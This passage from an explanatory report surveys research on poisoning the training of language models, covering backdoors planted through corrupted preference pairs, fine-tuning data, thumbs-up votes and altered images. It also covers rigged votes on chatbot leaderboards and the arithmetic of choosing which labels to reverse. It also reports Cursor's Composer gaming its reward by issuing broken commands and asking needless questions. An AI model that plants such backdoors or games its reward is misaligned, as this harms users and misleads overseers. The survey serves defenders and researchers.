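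The *Is poisoning a real threat* experiments gave DPO a reputation for being easy to poison. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, calls DPO "surprisingly susceptible" and cites the 0.5% figure. But that figure is for selected pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5% for RLHF, which is for random pairs. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of pairs under both methods, the results were similar. Selecting pairs did help more against DPO than against RLHF, where Rando and Tramèr had gained little by choosing the pairs with the widest difference in harmfulness. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspected that RLHF's two stages of learning make a carefully aimed attack less effective.

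More recently, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between the methods, even with random pairs, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on the same Anthropic preference data. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs, or both, using an ordinary English sentence as the trigger. They then counted how often the model complied with harmful test questions.

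Fine-tuning alone was easy to poison. Replacing 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the data (2%) with harmful answers to triggered prompts produced a success rate above 90%. Rando and Tramèr had found that fine-tuning did not spread the backdoor, but their attacker could only promote the worse of two existing answers, whereas the attacker in the newer experiment could supply a fully compliant one.

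Training on clean preference data then reduced the success rate to almost zero, with either DPO or RLHF. The backdoor seemed to have gone. When the preference pairs were poisoned too, it returned. On the smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the results for DPO were:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
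| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

With RLHF, by contrast, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on its own. When 2% of the refusal examples were poisoned as well, the attack succeeded on the larger models but not on the smallest. Clean training had suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it, and training with the corrupted reward model reinforced it again. A developer who tested poisoning at each stage separately would have concluded that RLHF was safe.

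This casts some doubt on the 5% threshold from 2023. Rando and Tramèr had also included their poisoned data in the fine-tuning stage, for simplicity. They wrote that the attack works even when the fine-tuning data is clean, but Sanderson and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same share of poisoned data. The two teams used different models, triggers and training settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

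The combined attack also requires coordination. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger, as two unconnected attackers would, poisoning one stage did not strengthen the attack on the other. One person could still contribute to both datasets. Katya wrote ideal answers on one project and rated conversations on another, though nothing indicates that the same developer bought both sets of data.

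Theory gives a more mixed answer. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how few preference pairs an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. They wrote the problem as:

minimise |D| subject to ‖π† − π_L‖₁ ≤ ε

D is the set of added pairs and |D| is its size. π† is the behaviour the attacker wants, π_L is the behaviour the model learns from the original and added data combined, and ε is the largest distance between the two that the attacker will accept. The analysis suggests that the further the attacker's target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay closer to that model than RLHF does. An attacker who wants a drastic change might therefore find RLHF easier to attack.

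The analysis assumes simplified models, in which a reward is a weighted sum of known features, and an attacker who knows the full training setup. Its result concerns distance from the starting model and does not address triggers specifically. The 2026 experiments are more direct evidence about trigger attacks that an annotator could carry out, and they suggest that DPO is more exposed.

### Learning a preference without acting on it

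Some poisoned DPO models learn what the attacker prefers but seldom act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who publish training data that raises a model's score on a standard test, to give developers a reason to use it. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour appeared in at least 82% of triggered test cases. They also tried DPO, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the planted behaviour was an unrequested negative remark about AI, which is unwanted but not dangerous.

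| Model | Planted answer more probable, before and after training | Planted behaviour on new prompts, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

The first two figures show that, after training, both models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in nearly every poisoned training pair. But they produced the backdoor behaviour much less often when they wrote their own replies.

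Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be DPO's use of relative preferences. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer a probability of one in a billion and the rejected answer one in a million. If training cuts the rejected answer's probability to one in ten billion, the attacker's answer becomes the more probable of the two, but the model is no more likely to produce it than before. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it directly raises the probability of the example answer.

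Another possible cause is that the models learned the training pairs without generalising fully to new prompts, and the test does not separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter for anyone who measures an attack by a model's learned preferences. The poisoned data also raised Qwen's helpfulness score by 18.3 percentage points, so a developer might have welcomed the data.

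### Correct labels and altered pictures

The attacks described so far all rely on a false label or a planted answer, which a second annotator could in principle question. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. They changed only the images, by amounts too small for people to notice. The prompts, answers and labels stayed as an honest annotator would have left them, so a second annotator would have no false label or planted answer to question.

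In one test, the attacker wanted the model to describe red traffic lights as green. Every poisoned pair showed a green light and preferred the answer "green" to "red", which was correct. The attack was in the pixels. Each training pair pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called a gradient, and small changes to an image can alter that direction. Jian and Yang adjusted the pixels to maximise the similarity between two gradients:

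similarity = ⟨g_t, g_p⟩ / (‖g_t‖ · ‖g_p‖)

Here g_p is the gradient of the DPO loss on the altered pairs, and g_t is the gradient of the model's margin on red lights, meaning how strongly it favours the right answer over the wrong one. Training moves the parameters against g_p. When the two gradients point the same way, each step that trains the model to identify green lights correctly also weakens its ability to identify red ones.

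With 2% of the preference data altered, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, called red lights green in 98% of test images and still described 97% of green lights correctly. Reversing labels without altering the images gave almost the same success rate, 98.5%, while random noise of the same strength gave 1%. In a second test, also with 2% of the data altered, the model identified photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden about 80% of the time. The attack worked on unaltered test images without a trigger, so ordinary users would get the wrong answers.

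The attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the gradients, which is possible when a developer starts from an openly published one. An annotator could carry out this attack only if they supplied the photographs as well as comparing answers. A reviewer who checked the labels would agree with all of them.

### From edited files to real annotators

Every team simulated the attacker by editing or adding to a dataset, and none placed a dishonest person in a working annotation project. Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner, Pathmanathan, Sanderson and Wu all used Anthropic's 2022 preference data, so several results that look independent may share the peculiarities of one dataset.

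A real annotator would have some advantages over the simulated ones. Rando and Tramèr point out that they had to use prompts and answers collected earlier from other models. An annotator on a live project talks to the model under development and can try different prompts until it produces a suitably harmful answer to reward. The annotator would also face obstacles that the simulations left out. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels, but other workers reviewed the results on Katya's first project. They also note that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so the attacker would need an accomplice.

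The models were also small. The largest chatbot in any of these attacks had 13 billion parameters, and the evidence on how size affects vulnerability is too inconsistent to support a confident prediction about the much larger models that companies sell. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between 7B and 13B models. In Sanderson and colleagues' RLHF experiments, only the smallest model resisted the combined attack. Jian and Yang found that the larger of two Qwen models was more vulnerable on one task and less on another.

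For some tasks, newer training methods use no preference labels, so annotators cannot plant a backdoor by reversing them. Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt using verifiable rewards, for this reason. None of these experiments measured what a dishonest author of tests or rubrics could do instead.

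## Manipulation through ordinary users' ratings

A chatbot user has much less influence over the training data than a paid annotator. The user can only write prompts and rate the model's answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether such a user could do more than encourage what the model already does, and make it repeat false claims or write insecure code for everyone else.

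### Getting a false answer to reward

One of their examples is an invented animal called a wag. If a user asks what a wag is, the model will normally reply that it knows of no such animal, so the attacker has nothing false to upvote. The attacker instead supplies two sentences, one describing the wag and one denying that it exists, and asks the model to pick one at random. Whenever the model picks the description, the attacker upvotes it. The model has only copied the false sentence from the prompt, but a developer who trains on the vote will treat that sentence as an answer that a user liked.

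Hillel and colleagues mostly trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad, which is what thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes provide. Its loss is:

loss = E[ 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z) ) ], where r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here f is the vote, +1 for up and −1 for down. The symbols r, β and σ have the same roles as in direct preference optimization (DPO), where r measures how much more likely answer y to prompt x has become since training began. The term z is the average of r over the answers the model would write to that prompt, so training compares each answer's r with this average.

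At the start, r and z are both zero and every vote has the same weight in this formula. But votes differ in how far they can move the model. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model writes the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote it only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. Each upvote then changes the model's internal score for that answer in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain cannot become much more probable. The average effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to:

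p × (1 − p)

When p is 0.5, this is 0.25. When p is 0.01 or 0.99, it is about 0.01, and the attacker would need roughly 25 times as many attempts for the same effect. Asking the model for a random choice brings p close to 0.5. GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 43% of trials and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the open model in the main experiments, gave it in 68%.

These votes teach the model to favour the false sentence only after a request to choose at random, which nobody else will make. For the attack to matter, the model must also favour the false sentence when people simply ask what a wag is. Hillel and colleagues therefore tried a second version, in which the attacker adds that ordinary question to the end of the prompt.

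### Multiple choice and open answers

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. A single account could plausibly supply 200 examples, since OpenAI capped prompts for InstructGPT at 200 per user. A script assembled the attacker's conversations and votes, so the experiments did not involve a live product.

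The team tested the trained model on multiple-choice questions, where it had to pick between a true statement and the planted one. The model also answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the planted content.

| Planted behaviour | Method | Poisoned examples | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% → 51%, or 65% with the question added | Reverted to the original answer |
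| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 34% → 81% | Reverted to the original answer |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

In the multiple-choice tests, a model choosing at random between two options would choose the false claim 50% of the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the model had stopped favouring the truth, and only the 65% result shows a clear preference for the false claim. The financial news result, 81%, is further from chance, but the rate was also higher before any poisoning because Zephyr-7B already often accepted false headlines about the stock market.

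In open answers, the false claims mostly disappeared. Hillel and colleagues varied the dataset's size and the attacker's share, up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, and the model still reverted to the answers it would have given before the attack. Planted claims appeared only when the attacker supplied half of a dataset of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of replies. Few real attackers could cast half the votes a developer trains on.

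The training method can plant false facts that the model repeats in open answers. When Hillel and colleagues gave the attacker direct access to the training data, so that it contained the ordinary question followed by the false answer, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open replies and 97% of multiple-choice questions. Both attacks used 200 poisoned examples, so most of the difference comes from the need to use a contrived prompt, since what the model learned from that prompt did not carry over well to ordinary conversation.

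The exception was insecure code, where the planted flaw appeared in 60% of open coding answers after the attack. The flaw was a setting that stops a program from checking a website's security certificate, which lets an attacker on the network impersonate the site and read or alter the traffic. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to override what it has learned with a new fact. Similar prompts may also have contributed. In the paper's examples, the attacker's prompt and the test question are both requests for code that contacts the same cryptocurrency exchange, so the result may not extend to code for other sites.

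DPO weakened the attack considerably. Hillel and colleagues call the effects "comparable to KTO", but 11% in multiple choice is far below 51% or 65%, and they don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. In the experiments on paid annotators, by contrast, DPO tended to be the easier method to poison. One difference is that those annotators used the same trigger in training and testing, while this attacker needs the effect to spread from one kind of prompt to another.

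In all these tests, the model's score on a short general-knowledge exam hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would have missed the attack. However, the ordinary feedback concerned unrelated subjects, and nobody in the simulation downvoted the planted claim. That is realistic for an imaginary animal, which honest users would never ask about, but many people ask about the stock market, and some would presumably downvote a false claim that it had crashed. Hillel and colleagues poisoned only small open models and could not examine the filters that commercial systems may have. They reported the problem to major providers.

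### Rigged votes in spam filters and rankings

Nobody appears to have publicly documented anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed chatbot through votes. User votes helped to make GPT-4o more flattering, but those users were sincere. An attack could go unrecognised, because a planted falsehood looks like any other chatbot mistake and only the developer can examine the votes behind it. In other systems that learn from users, people have been rigging votes since at least 2010.

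Email providers learn what spam looks like partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a Connecticut spammer for gaming Hotmail's filters through such votes. An associate of the spammer argued that people wanted the messages, since many users had moved them from their junk folders to their inboxes. The spammer was suspected of creating the accounts that did this for that purpose. In *Spam or ham*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts, which let their servers keep sending for longer. The team's detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts.

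The best-known case is Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded, but recommends limiting how much training data a small group of users can supply and testing each new filter against the old one before release. Bursztein also warns designers to assume that people will abuse any feedback mechanism. In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the app stores.

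Spammers have an easier task than the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*. They both write the message and vote on it, and the filter can only label it as spam or not spam, so they don't have to get the filter to produce the wrong label before they vote.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is more like modern chatbots but is a weaker precedent for manipulation through votes. Tay was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). PCWorld reported that the company blamed an attack but did not explain how it worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it had added the phrases to its vocabulary. If so, users changed Tay's behaviour through what they typed rather than through votes.

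Visitors' votes decide the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines the votes using the same Bradley–Terry model that turns preference pairs into rewards. These votes do not directly train the models. But *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) notes that researchers use data from open platforms like this to train reward models, so rigged votes could end up in training.

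To promote a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simple classifier that identified models from word counts, with over 95% accuracy for most models on the best prompts. In simulations based on past votes, raising the second-ranked model to first place took about 700 rigged votes. Casting those votes took 45,000 prompts, because the site picks models at random and the attacker has to keep asking until the target model appears.

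*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote on two other models can help the target. For instance, a vote against a rival just above the target lowers the rival's score, whichever model the rival is matched with. In a simulation on about 1.7 million past votes, an attacker who used every match in this way could raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes. That is a lot for a new model, since Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of only 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard.

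Both teams worked offline to avoid corrupting the real rankings, but Zhao and colleagues also ran a small test on the live site. On October 13, 2024, they used a program to submit 100 votes, and the site's bot detection did not stop them. They marked every match as a tie to limit the harm. Arena may have discarded the votes later, since it also checks past votes for unusual patterns. In January 2025, Arena said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings and that it was adding further checks, including logins.

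People also have a financial reason to manipulate the rankings, since they can bet on which company will lead. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists $266,000 in trading on whether the French company Mistral would top the Arena table at the end of January 2026. An anonymous person has claimed online to have rigged the rankings to win such bets, but this is unconfirmed.

### Products that learn from their users

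An attacker who votes on a chatbot may wait months for the next version and never learn whether the votes counted. Coding tools can learn much faster, because programmers constantly accept or reject what the tool suggests.

The clearest example is the programming tool Cursor. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor trained the model on these choices. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If a programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

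0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated; for example, it also depends on the suggestion's length. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

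Cursor extended the method in March 2026 to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns people's responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if they were only looking away from the screen.

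GitHub is less explicit about its Copilot tool. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub credits "developer feedback" with driving improvements to its code-completion models and reports that developers accept 12% more of the suggestions. It also uses reinforcement learning to train its model for predicting the next edit. But GitHub's statements do not establish whether it uses each acceptance as a reward in training or only measures its models by how often people accept their suggestions.

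A malicious Cursor user would have much the same powers as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*. The model writes the suggestion, but the user controls the surrounding code and decides whether to accept it. Fast updates would also let an attacker see within hours whether an attempt had worked. But the attacker's requests would be mixed in with hundreds of millions of others a day. How much that protects the model depends on whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

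Cursor mentions no filter for malicious users in its two posts. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues describe tests that check each new version for significant regressions, and monitoring that has caught the model exploiting flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

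Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is more likely to be caught when the feedback comes from people using the model for real work, because they complain when it fails. This is probably true of broken commands and needless questions. The argument is weaker for the flaw that Hillel and colleagues planted. Code that skips a certificate check still runs, so an honest programmer in a hurry may well accept it. A test of general coding ability could also miss the flaw.

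Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their own staff work. Each employee's choices would make up a much larger share of the feedback, so a dishonest employee would have more influence, though over fewer people's code.

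## How much corrupted feedback is enough

A larger dataset makes an attack harder if the attacker must corrupt a certain share of the feedback, but not if a fixed number of bad examples is enough. One common reason not to worry about a dishonest annotator is dilution, which assumes that the share matters. Many people supply the feedback and training averages over all of it, so one attacker's share should have a negligible effect. On this assumption, a thousand false labels among a million preference pairs would leave a chatbot practically unchanged.

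### One person's share

A large workforce reduces each person's share of the feedback, but the workforce is sometimes as small as InstructGPT's 40 contractors. A small share of the whole dataset can also be a large share of the examples on one subject. If a supplier sends all its tax questions to ten accountants, each provides a tenth of what the model learns about tax from that project. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, 90 poisoned refusals planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. They were 2% of the refusal examples but less than 0.4% of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples. Most of the 24,500 were ordinary instructions, which did little to teach the model when to refuse.

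The second premise, that training averages over the data, is roughly true of each training step. But honest examples can outweigh a false one only if they concern the same behaviour. A million honest pairs that never contain an attacker's trigger provide no direct evidence about how the model should respond to it.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger datasets protect a model against poisoning. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, each containing a normal opening, then a trigger, then random text. They also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of two existing models.

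| Stage | Model | Training data | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 | No backdoor |
| Pretraining | The same | The same | 250 | Gibberish after the trigger, at every size |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50–90 | German answers in over 80% of triggered tests |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Similar numbers at every dataset size | Harmful answers after the trigger |

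In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and the attack worked about equally well on both. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their GPT-3.5 Turbo results implies that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

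These results contradict the dilution argument for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the only stages the team tested. They apply to an annotator who writes example answers, but not necessarily to one who compares answers. The Llama test also favoured the attacker, because the team enlarged the dataset only with harmless questions and answers, always keeping the number of honest refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. A real safety dataset would probably contain many more refusals.

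Clean data gave more protection when it came after the poisoned data. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on about 100,000 harmless examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Further training to answer in English also nearly eliminated a German-language backdoor planted in another model during pretraining. So an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor with a few hundred documents, but later training could remove it before the product is released.

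### Percentages in preference training

Attacks on preference data have needed much more corrupted data. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the preference pairs to plant a backdoor through full RLHF. Hillel and colleagues used votes to insert false claims into open-ended answers, but this worked only when the attacker supplied half the data.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured how the effect grows with the dose in direct preference optimization (DPO). In one attack, they added the question "What do you think?" to some prompts as a trigger and rewrote the preferred answers to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. They varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For the open model Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, it was:

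log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Here f is the fraction of triggered replies that mention Tesla, and r is the poisoned fraction of the data. The curve gives:

| Poisoned share | Replies mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about four. Fu and colleagues' curve suggests that a minimal amount has little effect in this attack, with almost no change at 0.1%, although they concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. The curve also doesn't describe every case well. For the same model and the name Trump, it predicts mentions in an impossible 189% of replies at a dose of 3%.

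The share of poisoned data is also a poor predictor of an attack's success on its own. With 3% of the data poisoned, the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B raised the frequency of mentions by about 6 percentage points with the original trigger and by 97 points with "SUDO". The original trigger was an everyday question, which is presumably harder for a model to treat as a special signal. Across 22 models and four names, the average increase ranged from less than one percentage point to 82. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

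However, these experiments cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters. Fu, Sanderson, and Rando and Tramèr all varied the percentage of poisoned pairs within datasets of fixed size, so the number changed with it. Distinguishing the two would require a test like Souly and colleagues', with the same number of poisoned preference pairs in datasets of very different sizes.

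### What one reversed label does

A simplified model shows how much a single label can contribute. A log-linear policy represents each answer y to a prompt x as a list of numbers ψ(x, y), called features, such as the answer's length and politeness. The parameters θ are weights on those features, and the probability of y given x is proportional to exp(ψ(x, y) · θ).

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. Let d be the features of A minus the features of B, and let θ_ref be the parameters of the frozen reference model. The gap inside the DPO loss is then:

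z = β d · (θ − θ_ref)

The loss for the pair is −log σ(z). Its gradient, which training moves the parameters against, depends on the label:

honest label: −β σ(−z) d

reversed label: β σ(z) d

reversed minus honest: β [σ(z) + σ(−z)] d = β d

The last step follows because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1. The current parameters entered the expression only through z, which cancels, so reversing the label shifts the gradient by β times the feature difference at every point in training.

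For example, suppose β is 0.5 and A and B are two letters to a landlord. A is longer but less polite than B, so d = (0.8, −0.4), where the first number is the difference in length and the second is the difference in politeness.

| Point in training | Honest gradient | Gradient with label reversed | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, z = 0 | (−0.20, 0.10) | (0.20, −0.10) | (0.40, −0.20) |
| Later, z = 2 | (−0.05, 0.02) | (0.35, −0.18) | (0.40, −0.20) |

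As the model comes to favour A, the honest label has less effect and the reversed label has more, but the difference between them stays the same.

An attacker can use this to work out in advance which labels to reverse. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters, where the honest data would produce a total gradient of (−1.2, 0.6). Training will settle there only if the total gradient is zero, so the reversals must add up to (1.2, −0.6). Reversing three pairs like the one above is enough. Reversing a pair with the opposite feature difference would cancel one of those reversals. Random reversals include many such opposites, but an attacker can choose reversals that all push in the same direction.

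If every answer's feature list has a length of at most 1, one reversal can shift the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore still needs at least ‖g‖ / 2β reversals, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient to cancel. In the example, this ratio is 1.34, so the attacker needs at least two.

This calculation partly supports the dilution argument. The honest gradient is a sum over all the honest pairs, so 25 times as many similar pairs make it about 25 times as long, and the attacker needs about 25 times as many reversals. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the average loss instead of the sum, so K reversals among N pairs can shift the gradient by at most 2βK/N, which depends only on the attacker's share of the pairs. Similarly, Nika and colleagues proved that when attackers add new pairs, the number they need grows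 in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

A trigger could weaken this protection. Suppose a feature is present only when a harmful answer follows the trigger. Honest pairs never contain the trigger, so their difference on that feature is zero and they contribute nothing to its gradient, however many there are. The attacker still has to overcome the model's general preference for harmless answers, but small updates can add up over training if nothing opposes them. This may be why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. It would also mean that a large dataset protects a model better against a general shift in its preferences than against a backdoor.

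### Finding the right labels to reverse

To use the constant shift, an attacker must find a small set of reversals whose shifts add up to the target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* presents two methods. The faster, greedy method picks the pair whose shift is most closely aligned with the remaining gap, subtracts that shift, and repeats until the gap is small or the attacker reaches the limit on reversals. The slower method searches for the fewest reversals that reach the target, using a technique for finding nearby points in a high-dimensional grid. Under certain conditions, it is guaranteed to find them.

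The researchers tested both methods on a public dataset of human preferences, using a small language model to turn each answer into features. They chose some labels at random, calculated the shift those labels would cause, and tried to identify them from that shift with each method. In one test with 50 pairs, both methods found all 7 chosen labels. The slower one took 0.69 seconds and the greedy one about 0.00014 seconds. They also ran the greedy method on sets of 401 pairs with 10 labels to find, and it did better when the pairs' shifts pointed in more varied directions.

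These tests show that an attacker can quickly find which labels to reverse, but not that reversing a few labels is enough to produce whatever behaviour the attacker wants. The researchers built each target from a set of reversals, so they knew a solution existed. Seven labels out of 50 is 14% of the data, far more than most annotators could corrupt. The attacker also has to see every pair and know the features exactly, which is more plausible for an intruder at a supplier than for one of its annotators.

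Real chatbots are neural networks rather than log-linear policies. An attacker can still calculate how much reversing a label shifts the gradient, but that amount changes as the parameters change, so a plan made before training would be only approximate. In RLHF, the shift is constant for a simple reward model, but its effect on the chatbot trained with that model is harder to predict.

### Small doses at several stages

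The dilution argument covers one dataset at a time, but a developer trains a model on several in succession. Poisoning that looks harmless at each stage can succeed in combination, and Sanderson and colleagues call overlooking this the "single-attacker illusion."

If the team used all of the roughly 42,500 preference pairs in the dataset, their DPO percentages for the smallest model convert to these numbers of records:

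| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned pairs | Total records | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 640 | 92.8% |
| 23 | 425 | 448 | 100% |
| 90 | 213 | 303 | 60.8% |

The 23 poisoned refusals let the attacker do better with about 200 fewer records in total. Sanderson and colleagues describe the last attack as having a larger total budget (2% plus 0.5%) than the second (0.5% plus 1%). But the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, and the last attack used the fewest records, so its lower success rate does not prove that the attacker divided the budget badly.

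The stage at which poisoned data enters training matters too. The team trained 8-billion-parameter models with fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from a reward model whose training pairs were 5% poisoned. When only the fine-tuning data and the reward model were poisoned, the clean DPO stage between them largely suppressed the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted into the final stage. A malicious annotator may therefore need fewer bad labels if their work enters late in training, because less clean training follows.

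### From percentages to labels

Suppose each annotator labels 1,000 pairs. One dishonest annotator then controls 2.5% of a dataset of 40,000 pairs, but only 0.1% of a dataset of 1,000,000. If an attack's success depends on the share of corrupted pairs, an attack that needs 5% takes two dishonest annotators on the smaller dataset and 50 on the larger one. If it depends on the number of corrupted pairs, two are enough for both.

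Theory suggests that the success of attacks without a trigger depends on the share of feedback that is corrupted, rather than the number of corrupted examples. Whether share or number matters for backdoors in preference data remains an open question, but results from supervised fine-tuning give developers a reason to plan for the smaller number. The table applies doses from experiments on about 42,500 pairs to both sizes of dataset.

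| Successful trigger attack | Dose | Labels among 40,000 | Labels among 1,000,000 if the share decides | Labels among 1,000,000 if the number decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by score (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5% | 200 | 5,000 | 200 |
| DPO, random pairs, after poisoned fine-tuning (Sanderson and colleagues) | 1% | 400 | 10,000 | 400 |
| DPO, random pairs only (Sanderson and colleagues) | 1.5% | 600 | 15,000 | 600 |
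| RLHF, random pairs (Rando and Tramèr) | 5% | 2,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |

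## Detecting and limiting corrupted feedback

Most annotation quality checks exist to catch people who want to be paid without doing the work. A saboteur who works carefully most of the time can pass many of them, so other defences limit the harm a bad label can do without identifying who supplied it.

### Checks on the annotator

Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, and they let the supplier ban a person rather than just an account. According to Futurism, spammers exploited weak vetting at the supplier Scale AI to get paid for bogus work when it worked for Google. But people can get around identity checks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Amazon Mechanical Turk worker accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025)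 describes fake remote workers who researched software that might defeat live video identity checks.

A verified person may still submit someone else's judgement. The survey platform Prolific advertises its participants as ID-checked humans, yet *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot study on the platform copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons.

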